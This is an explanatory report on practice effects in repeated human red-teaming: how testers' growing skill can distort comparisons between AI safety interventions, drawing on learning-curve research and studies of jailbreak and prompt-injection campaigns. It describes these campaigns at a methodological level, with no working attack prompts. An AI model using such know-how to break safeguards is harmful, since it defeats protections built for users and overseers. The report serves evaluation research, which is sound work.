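# Practice effects in repeated human red-teaming: do testers' growing skills distort comparisons between safety interventions?

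## What does a red-teaming campaign measure, and what is a practice effect?

In AI red-teaming, people test an AI system by trying to make it break its safety rules. The name comes from military war games, where a "red team" plays the enemy, and it reached AI through computer security. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a typical exercise in which testers learn what the model must not do, then prompt it repeatedly, using different strategies, to get that behaviour.

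Developers often red-team a system, change its safeguards, red-team it again, and attribute the difference between the two results to the change. This is valid only if the testers' skill stayed the same, and people who have spent weeks attacking a system may have become better at it. If they have, the difference reflects both the new safeguards and the testers' improvement. Psychologists see the same problem in repeated intelligence and memory tests, and call it the practice effect.

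### How a campaign runs

A red-teaming campaign is a planned series of such sessions, and it begins with recruitment. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises and found that the human teams were either hand-picked experts or crowds from online work platforms and live events. The crowds had tighter time limits than the experts. For one of the larger campaigns, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws. The testers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic, the developer, offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a strategy that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in such a domain.

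Testers attack version 1 of the system, which consists of the model and its safeguards. An attack counts as a break if a human or automated judge decides that it produced the forbidden behaviour. The developer studies the breaks and changes the safeguards, and this change is the intervention. Testers then attack version 2, and the developer compares the results for the two versions.

Microsoft calls the loop the "break-fix" cycle, and *PyRIT* (2024), which presents the company's red-teaming software, describes it as something companies often do before a release. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) lists five stages in the cycle used for the Phi-3 family of small language models: assembling safety data, training on it, running automated evaluations, red-teaming the best candidates, and identifying weaknesses for the next round of training. Microsoft repeated the cycle several times and reported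 an average fall of 75% in harmful content.

That figure comes from running models with and without the safety training on one stored set of the red team's prompts. Because the prompts are fixed, any practice testers get between the two measurements does not affect it. But a fixed set also leaves out attacks that testers would adapt to a new defence, which is the reason to repeat human testing. *IH-Challenge* (2026), which introduces a dataset for training models to rank conflicting instructions, had testers refine their attacks step by step because this is, in its view, more adversarial and more realistic than using a static set.

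### Three ways to count breaks

Campaigns with live testers commonly use three measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacks judged to be breaks. Breaks per person-hour is the number of breaks divided by the total hours all testers spent. Time per break is the inverse, so a higher figure means a more robust version.

One real campaign supplies all the numbers. *Render Before Reading* (2026) is a study of a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI assistant reads. Seven expert testers spent 144 hours in total and submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 succeeded against at least one of the models under test. Simple division gives:

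- attack success rate: 386 / 2,894 = 13.3%
- breaks per person-hour: 386 / 144 = 2.7
- time per break: 144 / 386 hours = 22 minutes

Pace connects the success rate to the other two. These testers submitted about 20 attacks an hour, so a 13.3% success rate means about 2.7 successful attacks an hour.

Practice could therefore change one measure without changing another. Suppose, for illustration, that the same seven people learned to work twice as fast without choosing better attacks. They would submit 40 an hour, the success rate would stay at 13.3%, and time per break would drop to 11 minutes. If instead they learned to think longer and submit half as many attacks an hour, each twice as likely to work, the success rate would double and time per break would stay the same.

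The gap between the measures also appears across real studies. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty people tried to draw stereotyped content out of a model in 45-minute sessions, one of which ended ten minutes early. They succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts, a success rate of 63%, nearly five times that of the prompt-injection campaign. Yet time per break was 17 minutes, not far from the campaign's 22, because each attempt was a whole conversation averaging 6.7 turns. The two studies counted different behaviour as a break, so these figures do not show which system is safer. Another 14 of the 82 attempts were ambiguous. If the judges had counted those as successes, the success rate would have been 80% and time per break about 13 minutes, with no change in the model or the testers.

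A success rate also depends on whether it is counted per task or per attempt. In one campaign in *IH-Challenge*, testers broke the model GPT-5-Mini on 36.2% of 271 tasks, but they made about 33 attempts per task, and only 1.5% of attempts succeeded. A tester with more patience or more paid time could raise the per-task rate by making more attempts, without becoming more skilled at each one.

The time testers take to break a system is hard to average because many sessions end without a break. Suppose four testers attack a system. Three find a break, after 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and the fourth gives up after an hour. Averaging the three successful times gives 20 minutes, while dividing all 120 minutes of testing by the three breaks gives 40. Statisticians call the fourth tester's time censored, because it gives only a lower bound on how long that tester would have needed. An analysis that drops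 censored times makes the system look easier to break than it was.

Sometimes a whole campaign is censored because it ends without a break. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that their testers put in 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Time per break is undefined for that campaign because the number of breaks is zero, but the hours still give a lower bound on the true average. If breaks occur at random at a constant average rate of one per θ hours, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−T/θ), which falls below 5% only when θ is less than about T/3. So 4,720 hours without a break rule out, at the conventional 95% level, only true averages below roughly 1,600 hours. This calculation assumes a constant rate, which would not hold if testers learned as they went.

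A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a campaign of about 1,736 hours against a newer Anthropic system. It produced one serious break, after 30 hours of work. Total time per break is therefore about 1,736 hours, while discovery time is 30 hours, and most of the difference is the effort of people who found nothing. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also presents the strength of safeguards as discovery time, the time an expert took to find a universal attack. "Hours to break" can mean either quantity, so a comparison has to use the same one for both systems.

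### Practice effects and confounds

A cyclist who has just moved to a new city times her ride to work for a week. She then buys a lighter bicycle, times the ride for another week, and finds that it is four minutes shorter. The bicycle may be faster, but by the second week she also knows which lights stay red and which lane clogs up. Her knowledge of the route is a confound, which is something that changes along with the intervention (here the bicycle) and also affects the result. The practice effect is the part of the four-minute reduction that comes from having ridden the route before.

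In red-teaming, practice normally makes a new version's safeguards look weaker than they are. The campaign measures how quickly testers break each version, and testers who have improved through practice break version 2 sooner than they otherwise would. Practice causes a similar problem in repeated memory testing. According to *Beyond retest gains*, it can raise older people's scores enough to hide a real decline with age. It could hide a real improvement in safeguards in the same way.

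Practice does not always help. McGraw Hill's *Research Methods in Psychology* defines practice effects as the sum of positive influences, such as familiarity, and negative ones, such as boredom. A tester in the fifth week of working on the same forbidden questions may be both more skilled and more bored.

Three things can improve as red-teamers practise, and they carry over to a new version to different degrees. The first is general attacking skill, which includes knowing which approaches work on language models and when to abandon one. This should help against any version. The second is knowledge of one version's weak points. This helps a lot if the intervention left a weak point open and not at all if the intervention closed it. It may even waste time if a tester keeps trying a weak point that no longer exists. The third is familiarity with the interface and the judging rules, such as where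 to click, what the judge accepts as a break, and how much detail a forbidden answer must contain. This carries over completely as long as the developer keeps the same set-up, and it is unrelated to how robust either version is.

Research on cognitive tests divides the causes of rising scores in a similar way. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* credits Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007) with three groups of causes: a real gain in the ability being tested, test-specific strategies, and the fading of obstacles unrelated to that ability. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* gives anxiety, unfamiliarity and misunderstood rules as examples of these obstacles. The match with red-teaming is loose, particularly for knowledge of weak points, which is more like remembering the answers than using a strategy.

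Psychologists can partly tell these apart by changing the questions. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* summarises several meta-analyses in which people who retook an identical test gained 0.37 to 0.42 in standardised effect size, while those who took an alternate form gained 0.22 to 0.23. So over half of the gain remained when the questions changed, and nearly all of it remained when the new questions differed only on the surface. By analogy, if version 2 differs from version 1 only in one patched weakness, testers should still be able to use most of what they learned. But these figures come from cognitive tests and may not hold for red-teaming.

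Cunningham and colleagues found that giving red-teamers sample questions together with the scoring rubrics made their work significantly more efficient, which hints that knowing the judging rules helps. Testers without the rubrics would presumably have to learn those rules by trial and error, and their improvement would appear in a campaign's results as rising skill.

### When two success rates can be compared

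Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when a difference between two success rates supports a conclusion about safety. They start from the statistical distinction between an estimate and an estimand. The success rate from a campaign is an estimate. The estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to approximate, such as the probability that an attack of a specified kind succeeds. Claims about safety are about estimands, and success rates are only evidence about them.

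Their analogy is a drug trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. That comparison would be invalid however many patients took part, and they argue that red-teaming studies do the equivalent. One published comparison reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. The older method got one response per forbidden request, while the new one got 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds only 1% of the time will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

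Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask for two things. Conceptual coherence means that the estimands are comparable and that comparing them bears on the claim. Measurement validity means that the success rates measure those estimands. An automated judge's errors alone can undermine measurement validity. In their example, two systems have the same true success probability, 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it misses more real breaks on one system and raises more false alarms on the other. As a result, the expected success rates differ, at 0.46 and 0.60.

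They specify an estimand using a threat model with three parts. The success criteria define which responses count as undesirable. The distribution of goals describes which forbidden requests attackers pursue, and how often. The conditions cover "constraints, resources, information, and other factors" that govern the attack, such as whether attackers develop their attacks on the target itself or on another system. Changing any part between version 1 and version 2 changes the estimand.

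The skill of human testers seems to be one of the conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues never name it, but including it takes only a small inference, because what a tester has learned is information and experience is a resource. Two other sources come close to naming it. CSET lists the composition of the red team among the reasons why results may change over time, along with changes in the model and its guardrails. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that participant expertise was one of thirteen dimensions on which instructions differ. They also ran 22,500 simulated attacks in which they varied the instructions but kept the same attacking model. Instructions with examples were associated with higher success rates, and explicit definitions of harm with lower ones. Because the attackers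 were AI models, the experiment did not test human learning, but it shows that a success rate can change for reasons outside the system under test.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that repeating a procedure exactly is not enough to make a comparison valid. In their example, a developer runs the same benchmark on two successive versions of a model, but the comparison is worthless because the benchmark's questions have entered the second version's training data. When a red team returns, it is the testers who have learned rather than the model, but this also means that the measuring instrument has changed between measurements.

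A little notation makes the problem exact. Let α(V, k) be the probability that an attack on version V succeeds when the testers have skill k. Testers reach version 1 with skill k₁ and version 2 with skill k₂. The observed difference then estimates

α(V₂, k₂) − α(V₁, k₁) = [α(V₂, k₁) − α(V₁, k₁)] + [α(V₂, k₂) − α(V₂, k₁)].

The left bracket is the intervention's effect against attackers of the original skill, and the right bracket is the effect of practice. Separating them requires α(V₂, k₁), the success rate the testers would have had against version 2 before they learned anything from version 1. A campaign that sends the same people to version 1 and then to version 2 doesn't measure it. A developer who worries mainly about experienced attackers may reasonably prefer to compare both versions at skill k₂, but that requires α(V₁, k₂), and measuring it means sending the practised testers back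 to version 1.

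## How does skill grow with practice?

How much a tester's skill rises between version 1 and version 2 depends on how fast people improve at a repeated task and when they stop improving. Psychologists have studied this for about a century, mostly by timing people as they repeat a task. Their times nearly always fall, quickly at first and then more slowly. The best-known equation for this pattern is the power law of practice, in which time per task falls as a power of the number of tasks already done.

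### The power law

In full, the law is

T = A + B(N + E)^(−α)

T is the time a person takes to do a task for the Nth time. A is the minimum time, which no amount of practice can reduce. For instance, a worker on a machine cannot go faster than the machine runs. B is how much longer than A a complete beginner takes. E is earlier experience, counted in the same units as N. The exponent α, which is unrelated to the success probability α(V, k) above, sets how steeply T falls with practice.

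When A and E are zero, the law becomes T = BN^(−α). Doubling N then multiplies the time by 2^(−α), however much practice the person already has. If α is 0.3, each doubling cuts the time by about 19%. A task that takes 60 minutes at first would take about 49 minutes the second time, 40 the fourth, 32 the eighth, and 30, half the original time, the tenth. Taking logarithms gives log T = log B − α log N, so the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

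E matters because red teams often mix beginners with veterans. With α at 0.3 and no floor, another 100 tasks would make a tester who had already done 100 tasks 19% faster, but one who had already done 1,000 less than 3% faster.

Snoddy described the law in 1926 in a study of people learning to trace a figure they could see only in a mirror. Crossman found the same pattern in 1959 among cigar makers, who kept getting faster over years of work. In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom combined these results with others, including experiments on reading inverted text and scanning a display for targets, and argued that one law covered them all. In *Learning by Chunking* (1982), Rosenbloom and Newell wrote that it holds "over the full range of human tasks".

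One of their main examples is an experiment that Seibel published in 1963. People faced ten lights and ten buttons. When some of the lights came on, they had to press the matching buttons as quickly as possible. There are 1,023 possible patterns, and response times followed a power law over more than 75,000 trials, or about 75 for each pattern.

Rosenbloom and Newell's explanation is that people learn in chunks. A beginner deals with each light separately. After some practice, two lights that have come on together become a single chunk, which the person can answer in one step. Small chunks later combine into bigger ones. Handling a chunk takes less time than handling its parts, and people form new chunks at a roughly constant rate. Improvement still slows down, because large patterns come up less often than small ones. A chunk of nine lights saves more time than a chunk of two, but it is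 rarely needed.

They built a computer model of this. In a simplified version, each trial took 13 processing steps plus 31 for every chunk used, so a display took 168 steps when handled as five chunks and 44 when handled as one. Over 72,633 simulated trials, the simplified version produced a power curve much like the human one.

Rosenbloom and Newell's model could not generate a method for doing the task, so they had to supply a working one at the start. They wanted to explain the improvement that continues long after people can do a task without mistakes. Their theory is about getting faster at something one already knows how to do, but much of a red-teamer's work is finding out what to do.

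### The averaging problem

Much of the early evidence for the power law came from curves averaged over many people. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000), in *The Power Law Repealed*, looked at individual learners instead and found that an exponential curve fitted them better:

T = A + Be^(−λ(N − 1))

Here λ is the learning rate. With every task, an exponential learner cuts the same fraction of the time that practice can still save. For a power-law learner that fraction is roughly α/(N + E), which shrinks as N grows. So exponential learners soon finish learning, while power-law learners keep improving slowly for a very long time.

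Averaging exponential curves can produce a power curve. In the table, two people both start 60 minutes above their floor. The fast learner loses half of the remaining excess with each task and the slow learner loses a tenth, so both follow exact exponential curves. The last column gives a power curve, 138/(N + 1.3), for comparison. All figures are minutes above the floor.

| Task | Fast learner | Slow learner | Average | Power curve |
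|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 30.0 | 54.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| 3 | 15.0 | 48.6 | 31.8 | 32.1 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 43.7 | 25.6 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 35.4 | 18.7 | 18.9 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 28.7 | 14.6 | 14.8 |

Over the earlier tasks, the power curve stays within half a minute of the average, although neither person follows a power law. The average drops by 30% after the first task, 24% after the second and 19% after the third. These percentages shrink because the fast learner soon has almost no room left to improve, so nearly all later change comes from the slow learner. By the thirtieth task, the true average is 1.4 minutes but the power curve predicts 4.4, so a forecast based on it would underestimate the improvement.

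The average of many learners' exponential curves can match a power law exactly. If learning rates λ vary between people according to a gamma distribution, a common family of skewed curves, with shape k and rate b, then the average of e^(−λN) is (b/(b + N))^k. This is a power law with E = b and α = k. *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting* (2011) proved mathematically that averaging produces power functions, a claim previously based on simulations.

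A red team's result is also an average over people, so a power curve might describe a team well even if it described none of the individual testers. In that case, the exponent α would partly reflect how much the testers differ, so a developer could not apply one team's exponent to a team with different members.

### Slow starts, jumps and slumps

The power law and the exponential both assume that improvement slows steadily from the first task onward. *Refining the Law of Practice*, by Evans, Brown, Mewhort and Heathcote, noted clear exceptions to this pattern and compared a wider set of curves. In most of the types of experiment it examined, the results supported a delayed exponential, in which people improve slowly at first and rapidly later. If red-teamers learn this way, a short pilot could show almost no improvement just before their skill starts to grow fastest.

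People can also improve suddenly. Someone adding a long column of numbers one at a time may notice that some pairs make ten, and from then on do the sum in half the time. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes a study of four tasks, including a verbal fluency game, in which the group averages followed smooth power curves but individual learners' results jumped. Some defenders of the power law accept such jumps and apply the law to each strategy separately. On this view, times fall smoothly while a person keeps to one strategy and drop suddenly when they find a better one.

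Jumps in skill are hard to identify, however. A smooth curve often fits data that seem to contain steps, and according to the Psychonomic Society, telling the two apart takes a very large number of observations. Red-teaming campaigns may have too few, since they produce far fewer successful attacks than laboratory experiments produce button presses.

Performance can also get worse for a while. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) followed one person's long-term learning of a simple assembly task and found that the power law was only a first approximation, because progress also included slumps and breakthroughs. It traced one slump to a mismatch between the worker's level of skill and the surroundings in which they used it, not to forgetting. In red-teaming, a developer deliberately creates this kind of mismatch by changing the defence that testers have learned to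 attack.

### Gains on repeated tests

Research on repeated cognitive tests is closer to red-teaming in one way, because people come back after days, weeks or months instead of doing thousands of trials in a row. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) pooled 50 studies with 134,436 participants and found that scores rose by an average of 0.26 standard deviations on retesting. *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again* (Schleicher, Van Iddekinge and colleagues) restated the results of that analysis in percentiles, so that someone who began at the 50th percentile would reach the 60th on the second test and the 71st on the third.

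Most of those studies took place in education, but the gains also appear when jobs are at stake. Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr (2002), in *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, followed 4,726 candidates for law enforcement jobs who retook identical tests. Their scores rose from the first attempt to the second, and from the second to the third.

Researchers disagree about when the gains stop, which seems to depend on what they measure. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) combined 122 studies and found no further rise in scores after the third test. *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) found larger and longer-lasting gains on tests that ask people to hold information in mind while using it. Scores were 0.28 standard deviations above the first test on the second, 0.51 on the third and 0.81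 on the fourth. Later increases were not statistically significant.

Response times kept improving for longer. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests*, Scharfen, Blum and Holling's meta-analysis of 36 studies, found that times were 0.24 standard deviations shorter on the second test, 0.37 on the third and 0.50 on the fourth, with no sign of a plateau. By analogy, red-teamers' time per break might keep falling after their attack success rate levels off.

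These figures also allow a rough check on the power law. If each test counts as one unit of practice and α is small, the improvement from the second test to the third should be about 58% of the first improvement, and the improvement from the third to the fourth about 42%. In the meta-analysis, they were 55% and 56%. The second improvement therefore fits the law well and the third is larger than predicted, though few of the studies ran four tests.

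People improved more on more complex tasks. By the third test, times had fallen by 0.43 standard deviations on tasks that involved choosing, comparing or holding back a response. The drop was 0.13 on tasks that required only a basic reaction, and it was not statistically significant. Red-teaming is much more complex than any of these tasks, which would suggest larger gains if the trend continued that far.

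Some people may also gain more from practice than others. Schleicher and colleagues cite a 1984 meta-analysis by Kulik and others in which people of low, medium and high ability gained 0.17, 0.40 and 0.80 standard deviations. But Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026), in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, tested 203 people three times and found no significant differences between them in how fast their overall scores rose. The average gain was unusually large, about two thirds of a standard deviation per session, and did not shrink between sessions. A sample of 203 could easily miss moderate differences between people, so this finding does not overturn the older one.

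*Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* explains the advantage of high-ability test-takers with the strategy refinement hypothesis, which holds that people remember which strategies worked on which kinds of question and gradually get better at picking the right one. They can do this only when a question leaves them attention to spare, for example when they have at least a 70% chance of getting it right. High-ability test-takers meet more such questions, so they get more chances to learn. The hypothesis also fits the finding that practice improves scores on the kind of test practised but not general ability.

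A new set of questions doesn't always reduce the gain. The meta-analyses of general cognitive tests found smaller gains with alternate forms, but in the working-memory analysis people gained 0.32 standard deviations on identical tests and 0.30 on alternate ones, which was not a significant difference. Scharfen, Jansen and Holling suspect that many of the alternate forms used the same digits, letters or positions in a new order. *Scoring Higher the Second Time Around* (Calamia, Markon and Tranel, 2012), which covered nearly 1,600 results from neuropsychological tests, found that alternate forms did affect the size of the gain in many cases, as did age and the time between tests.

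### Forgetting between sessions

Skill fades during a break, but apparently slowly. In the working-memory tests, the gain was 0.32 standard deviations for an immediate retest and shrank by about 0.005 for each week between tests. At that rate, it would take about 64 weeks to disappear. After an eight-week pause, which might be enough time for a developer to rebuild its safeguards, the gain would still be about 0.28.

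The 64-week figure is an extrapolation, since half the groups took their second test within about three weeks. Other research suggests that gains in response time on mental speed tests would take about five years to vanish, and earlier estimates for cognitive tests range from two to thirteen years. If red-teaming skill lasts even as long as the shortest of these estimates, a gap of a few weeks between versions will not return testers to their original skill level.

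What testers forget may matter as much as how quickly they forget it. A tester who returns after three months may have forgotten the exact wording of a successful attack but still remember the idea behind it. The retest studies measure only the total gain, so they cannot show whether testers forget the wording or the idea first.

### Does the law apply to red-teaming?

Parts of red-teaming closely resemble the tasks in these experiments. Testers make many similar attempts. The prompt-injection campaign described earlier averaged about 20 attacks an hour, and the testers in *IH-Challenge* made about 33 attempts per task. They also get quick feedback, because the model usually replies within seconds, although a judge's verdict on whether the reply counts as a break can take longer. Testers' improvement at reading replies, editing prompts and using the interface could plausibly follow a power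 law or an exponential.

Red-teaming differs from Seibel's task, in which participants always knew which buttons to press and only had to press them faster. A red-teamer does not know in advance which attack will succeed, or whether any will. Time per break therefore depends on both the time per attempt and the chance that an attempt succeeds. The evidence for the power law mainly concerns the time per attempt, and nothing in the practice literature implies that the chance of success improves along the same curve.

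Testers may be slow to get better at finding attacks. Only 13.3% of attempts succeeded in the prompt-injection campaign, and only 1.5% in the *IH-Challenge* campaign against GPT-5-Mini, both far below the 70% at which strategy refinement is supposed to work well. Pallentin and colleagues found the largest retest gains in memory and the smallest in creativity, and inventing attacks probably depends more on creativity. But a red-teamer can improve suddenly and by a large amount with one good idea, which they can then reuse across many forbidden questions, and a smooth learning curve would describe that kind of improvement badly.

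Red-teaming also differs from the laboratory task because the safeguards can change. In the laboratory, the lights and buttons are the same on the last trial as on the first, so everything a person has learned stays useful. When a developer changes the safeguards, some of the testers' practice may lose its value, and it is no longer clear what N + E should be at the start of version 2. Testers resume the curve where they left it if everything carries over, and go back to the beginning if nothing does. Most interventions presumably fall in between.

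For these reasons, the power law and the exponential are both only hypotheses about red-teamers, and testing either would take a lot of data. If breaks arrive at random, the time to each break has a standard deviation as large as its mean, even when skill is constant. At α = 0.3, a single doubling of practice would reduce the time per break by 19%. A campaign would need about 180 breaks before the doubling and 180 after it just for a drop of that size to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. The prompt-injection campaign, with 386 successful attacks in all, would barely have been large enough, and only if its seven testers and several target models had been interchangeable.

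## Do red-teamers get better during a campaign?

Red-teamers probably get better during a campaign, but researchers have hardly measured this. The best evidence comes from a 2020 experiment on chatbots far weaker than today's, in which paid workers became slightly more successful with each task they completed. Two studies from 2025 together involved more than 2,700 attackers, but their main results don't show how success changed with practice.

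### Practice across tasks and within a conversation

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, tried to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies. Each job paired a worker with one bot, and workers could take several jobs. Other people then judged the bots' replies. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate the separate effects of several factors on the odds of an unsafe reply. The factors included the bot, the instructions, the number of jobs the worker had taken so far, and how far the conversation had gone.

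The odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 4% with each job. Over ten jobs, that compounds to about 49%, which would raise a 10% chance to 14%.

Unsuccessful workers might have left, which would make the group appear to improve even if nobody learned anything. The researchers therefore controlled for the total number of jobs each worker eventually did. Each extra job in that total was associated with about 6% higher odds of success, and workers who went on to do more jobs were already more successful during their first one. Without this control, the estimated effect of practice would have included this selection effect, which was larger than the effect of practice itself.

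The regression also separated practice from a change in the instructions. Some workers received newer instructions, which advised them to ask open questions instead of swearing at the bot. The newer instructions raised the odds by about 21%, roughly as much as five more jobs would have. A developer that improves its instructions between two versions of a model could easily mistake the effect for testers' growing skill or for weaker safeguards.

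Workers improved much faster within a conversation. Each further utterance raised the odds by about 15%, so the odds at the fourteenth would be more than five times those at the second. The researchers think workers were finding the weak points of the particular bot they were talking to. That is plausible, but the workers' own messages also became more offensive as conversations went on. Because a chatbot's reply depends on everything said before it, some bots may just have been matching that tone.

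If the researchers are right, general attacking skill grew slowly in this experiment, but knowledge of a single target grew fast. Workers could face a different bot in their next job, where that knowledge might be useless. A developer's version 2 is usually the same model with altered safeguards, so red-teamers could probably reuse more of what they had learned.

The experiment can't show whether learning slowed down, because the regression assumed that every job raised the odds by the same proportion. The 4% is also a net figure, which combines any gain from practice with any loss from boredom. For their main safety comparison, the researchers tested the models on 180 stored conversations rather than with live attacks, partly so that differences in workers' experience would not affect the result.

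### Rounds against an improving model

Some research on training data resembles a series of red-teaming campaigns. People attack a model, researchers retrain it on the successful attacks, and people attack the retrained model. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) describes three rounds of this with software that detects offensive messages. Workers had to write offensive messages that the detector marked as safe. They could score up to five points per round, with two tries at each point. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original detector and the latest one.

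| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 5 | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.6 |
| Messages that got past the original detector | 74.3% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Messages that got past every detector in use | 74.3% | 31.1% | 18.3% |

The falling scores are poor evidence about the workers' skill, because the workers faced a tougher detector each time. But the original detector never changed, and the share of messages that got past it rose by nine percentage points. Growing skill would produce this rise, but so would several other things. Different people may have taken part in different rounds. A tougher target may have led even newcomers to write more subtly from the start. Workers who were struggling to score may have sent milder messages, which any detector would let through more often.

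The attacks did change. Between the first and third rounds, the share of collected messages containing profanity fell from 2.6% to 1.2%, while the share containing the word "not" rose from 5.8% to 9.8%. Dinan and colleagues then let workers attack by continuing a conversation instead of writing a single message, and the average score recovered to 2.89 against their best detector so far. The new format made new attacks possible, so a score can rise without any growth in skill.

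Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, also ran three rounds, but on a task unrelated to safety. A model read a passage and a statement, then judged whether the statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Workers wrote statements they hoped it would misjudge. On Wikipedia passages, the share of statements that it was confirmed to have misjudged fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 6.9% in the third. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had improved, but only "assuming constant annotator quality" and passages of constant difficulty. They also increased pay as the rounds got harder and raised the limit on tries from five to ten after the first round.

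Their figures weakly suggest that workers got faster at each try. The average time per confirmed error was 199 seconds in the first round, 355 in the second and 337 in the third, while the average number of tries rose from 3.4 to 6.4 to 7.4. Dividing time by tries gives roughly 59, 56 and 46 seconds per try. This drop fits the practice literature, and it occurred even though the model was becoming harder to fool. But it is based only on a ratio of two averages, and higher pay or a change of workers could also explain it.

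Nie and colleagues expected workers to learn the weak points of a particular model. From the second round on, they trained several models and picked one at random for each turn, so that workers couldn't focus on the weaknesses of just one. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), a later analysis of the same data, similarly predicted that workers would explore at first and then converge on whatever kind of reasoning the current model found hardest. In the first round, that seems to have been numerical reasoning. A model trained on the first round's data should do better with numbers, and the workers would have to start exploring again. Neither paper measured this in individual workers.

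### Twenty rounds against a model that never changed

The best test of whether a group of attackers improves against a fixed target found no visible improvement. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of a simpler version of the same task. One group of 104 workers attacked a model that stayed the same throughout, while a separate group of 121 attacked a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The rate at which workers fooled the model stayed roughly constant in the first group and fell in the second.

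This result may be compatible with the 2020 chatbot experiment, although the two seem to conflict. The group facing the unchanged model wrote 11,000 statements in sets of ten, an average of only about eleven sets per worker. If practice raised the odds of success by 4% per set, the odds for a worker who stayed to the end would have risen by only about half. If newcomers kept replacing experienced workers, the group would have improved by less. Wallace and colleagues attributed the fluctuations between rounds to differences in workers' success rates, and a slow upward trend would be easy to miss among those fluctuations.

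Workers did seem to learn within a set. The researchers asked for ten statements about one passage because this helped people understand the model's behaviour and led to harder examples. However, sentence structure became steadily more complex only in the group facing the retrained model. The other group showed no such trend over twenty rounds, so the change was probably caused by the retraining rather than by practice. In red-teaming, a new defence can likewise cause testers to change their methods, which an observer might mistake for accumulated skill.

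### Larger studies without learning curves

Anthropic ran a much larger exercise between November 2021 and June 2022. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks from 324 workers, who rated their own success after each conversation. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each. That would be enough to estimate a learning curve, but the statistical analysis gave each worker a constant level of ability and had no term for experience. Other researchers can't easily estimate the curve themselves, because the documented fields of the public dataset identify the worker behind each attack but not its date or its place in that worker's sequence.

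Some of these workers got faster by writing a template and reusing it with only a few words changed. Most workers earned a fixed sum for each set of five conversations, so working faster raised their hourly pay.

A more recent study, *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025), comes closest to the design needed to answer this question. Its two experiments had 521 and 554 participants, recruited through Prolific, a company that supplies people for research. Each person had three chats with the same small model, Mistral-7B, and tried to make it produce harassing replies. Software scored every reply immediately. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and planned to look at learning, but their September 2025 draft does not report results separately for the first, second and third chats.

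Those results would be valuable, especially for the group whose pay depended only on harassment. The target and instructions stayed the same, and everyone was supposed to complete all three chats, so a rise in scores from a person's first chat to their third would be hard to explain by weak testers leaving or by an easier target. But it would cover only the beginning of learning, since the median participant finished in 34 minutes in one experiment and 37 in the other.

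Public games last longer but have more dropouts. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attacks on 30 puzzles in Crucible, an online game in which players try to get past a language model's protections. The data cover 1,674 players over 400 days. Half of the players made 18 attacks or fewer, while one made 37,698, more than a sixth of the total.

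One numbered series of six puzzles shows how hard such data are to interpret. Of the 394 players who tried the first puzzle, 73% solved it; of the 122 who tried the sixth, 45% did. If the later puzzles were harder, the remaining players may have been improving and still solved a smaller share of them. Or they may have been the strongest players from the start. Crucible also replaced the underlying model in some puzzles during the study, so people attempting the same puzzle were not always attacking the same model.

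Crucible players could also change their performance abruptly by writing a program to attack for them. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. Players who used automation solved 69.5% of the puzzles they automated, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Stronger players may have been more likely to automate, so the gap does not measure how much automation would help an average tester. But a red-teamer who learns to write such a program between version 1 and version 2 could break far more tasks while succeeding on a smaller share of attempts.

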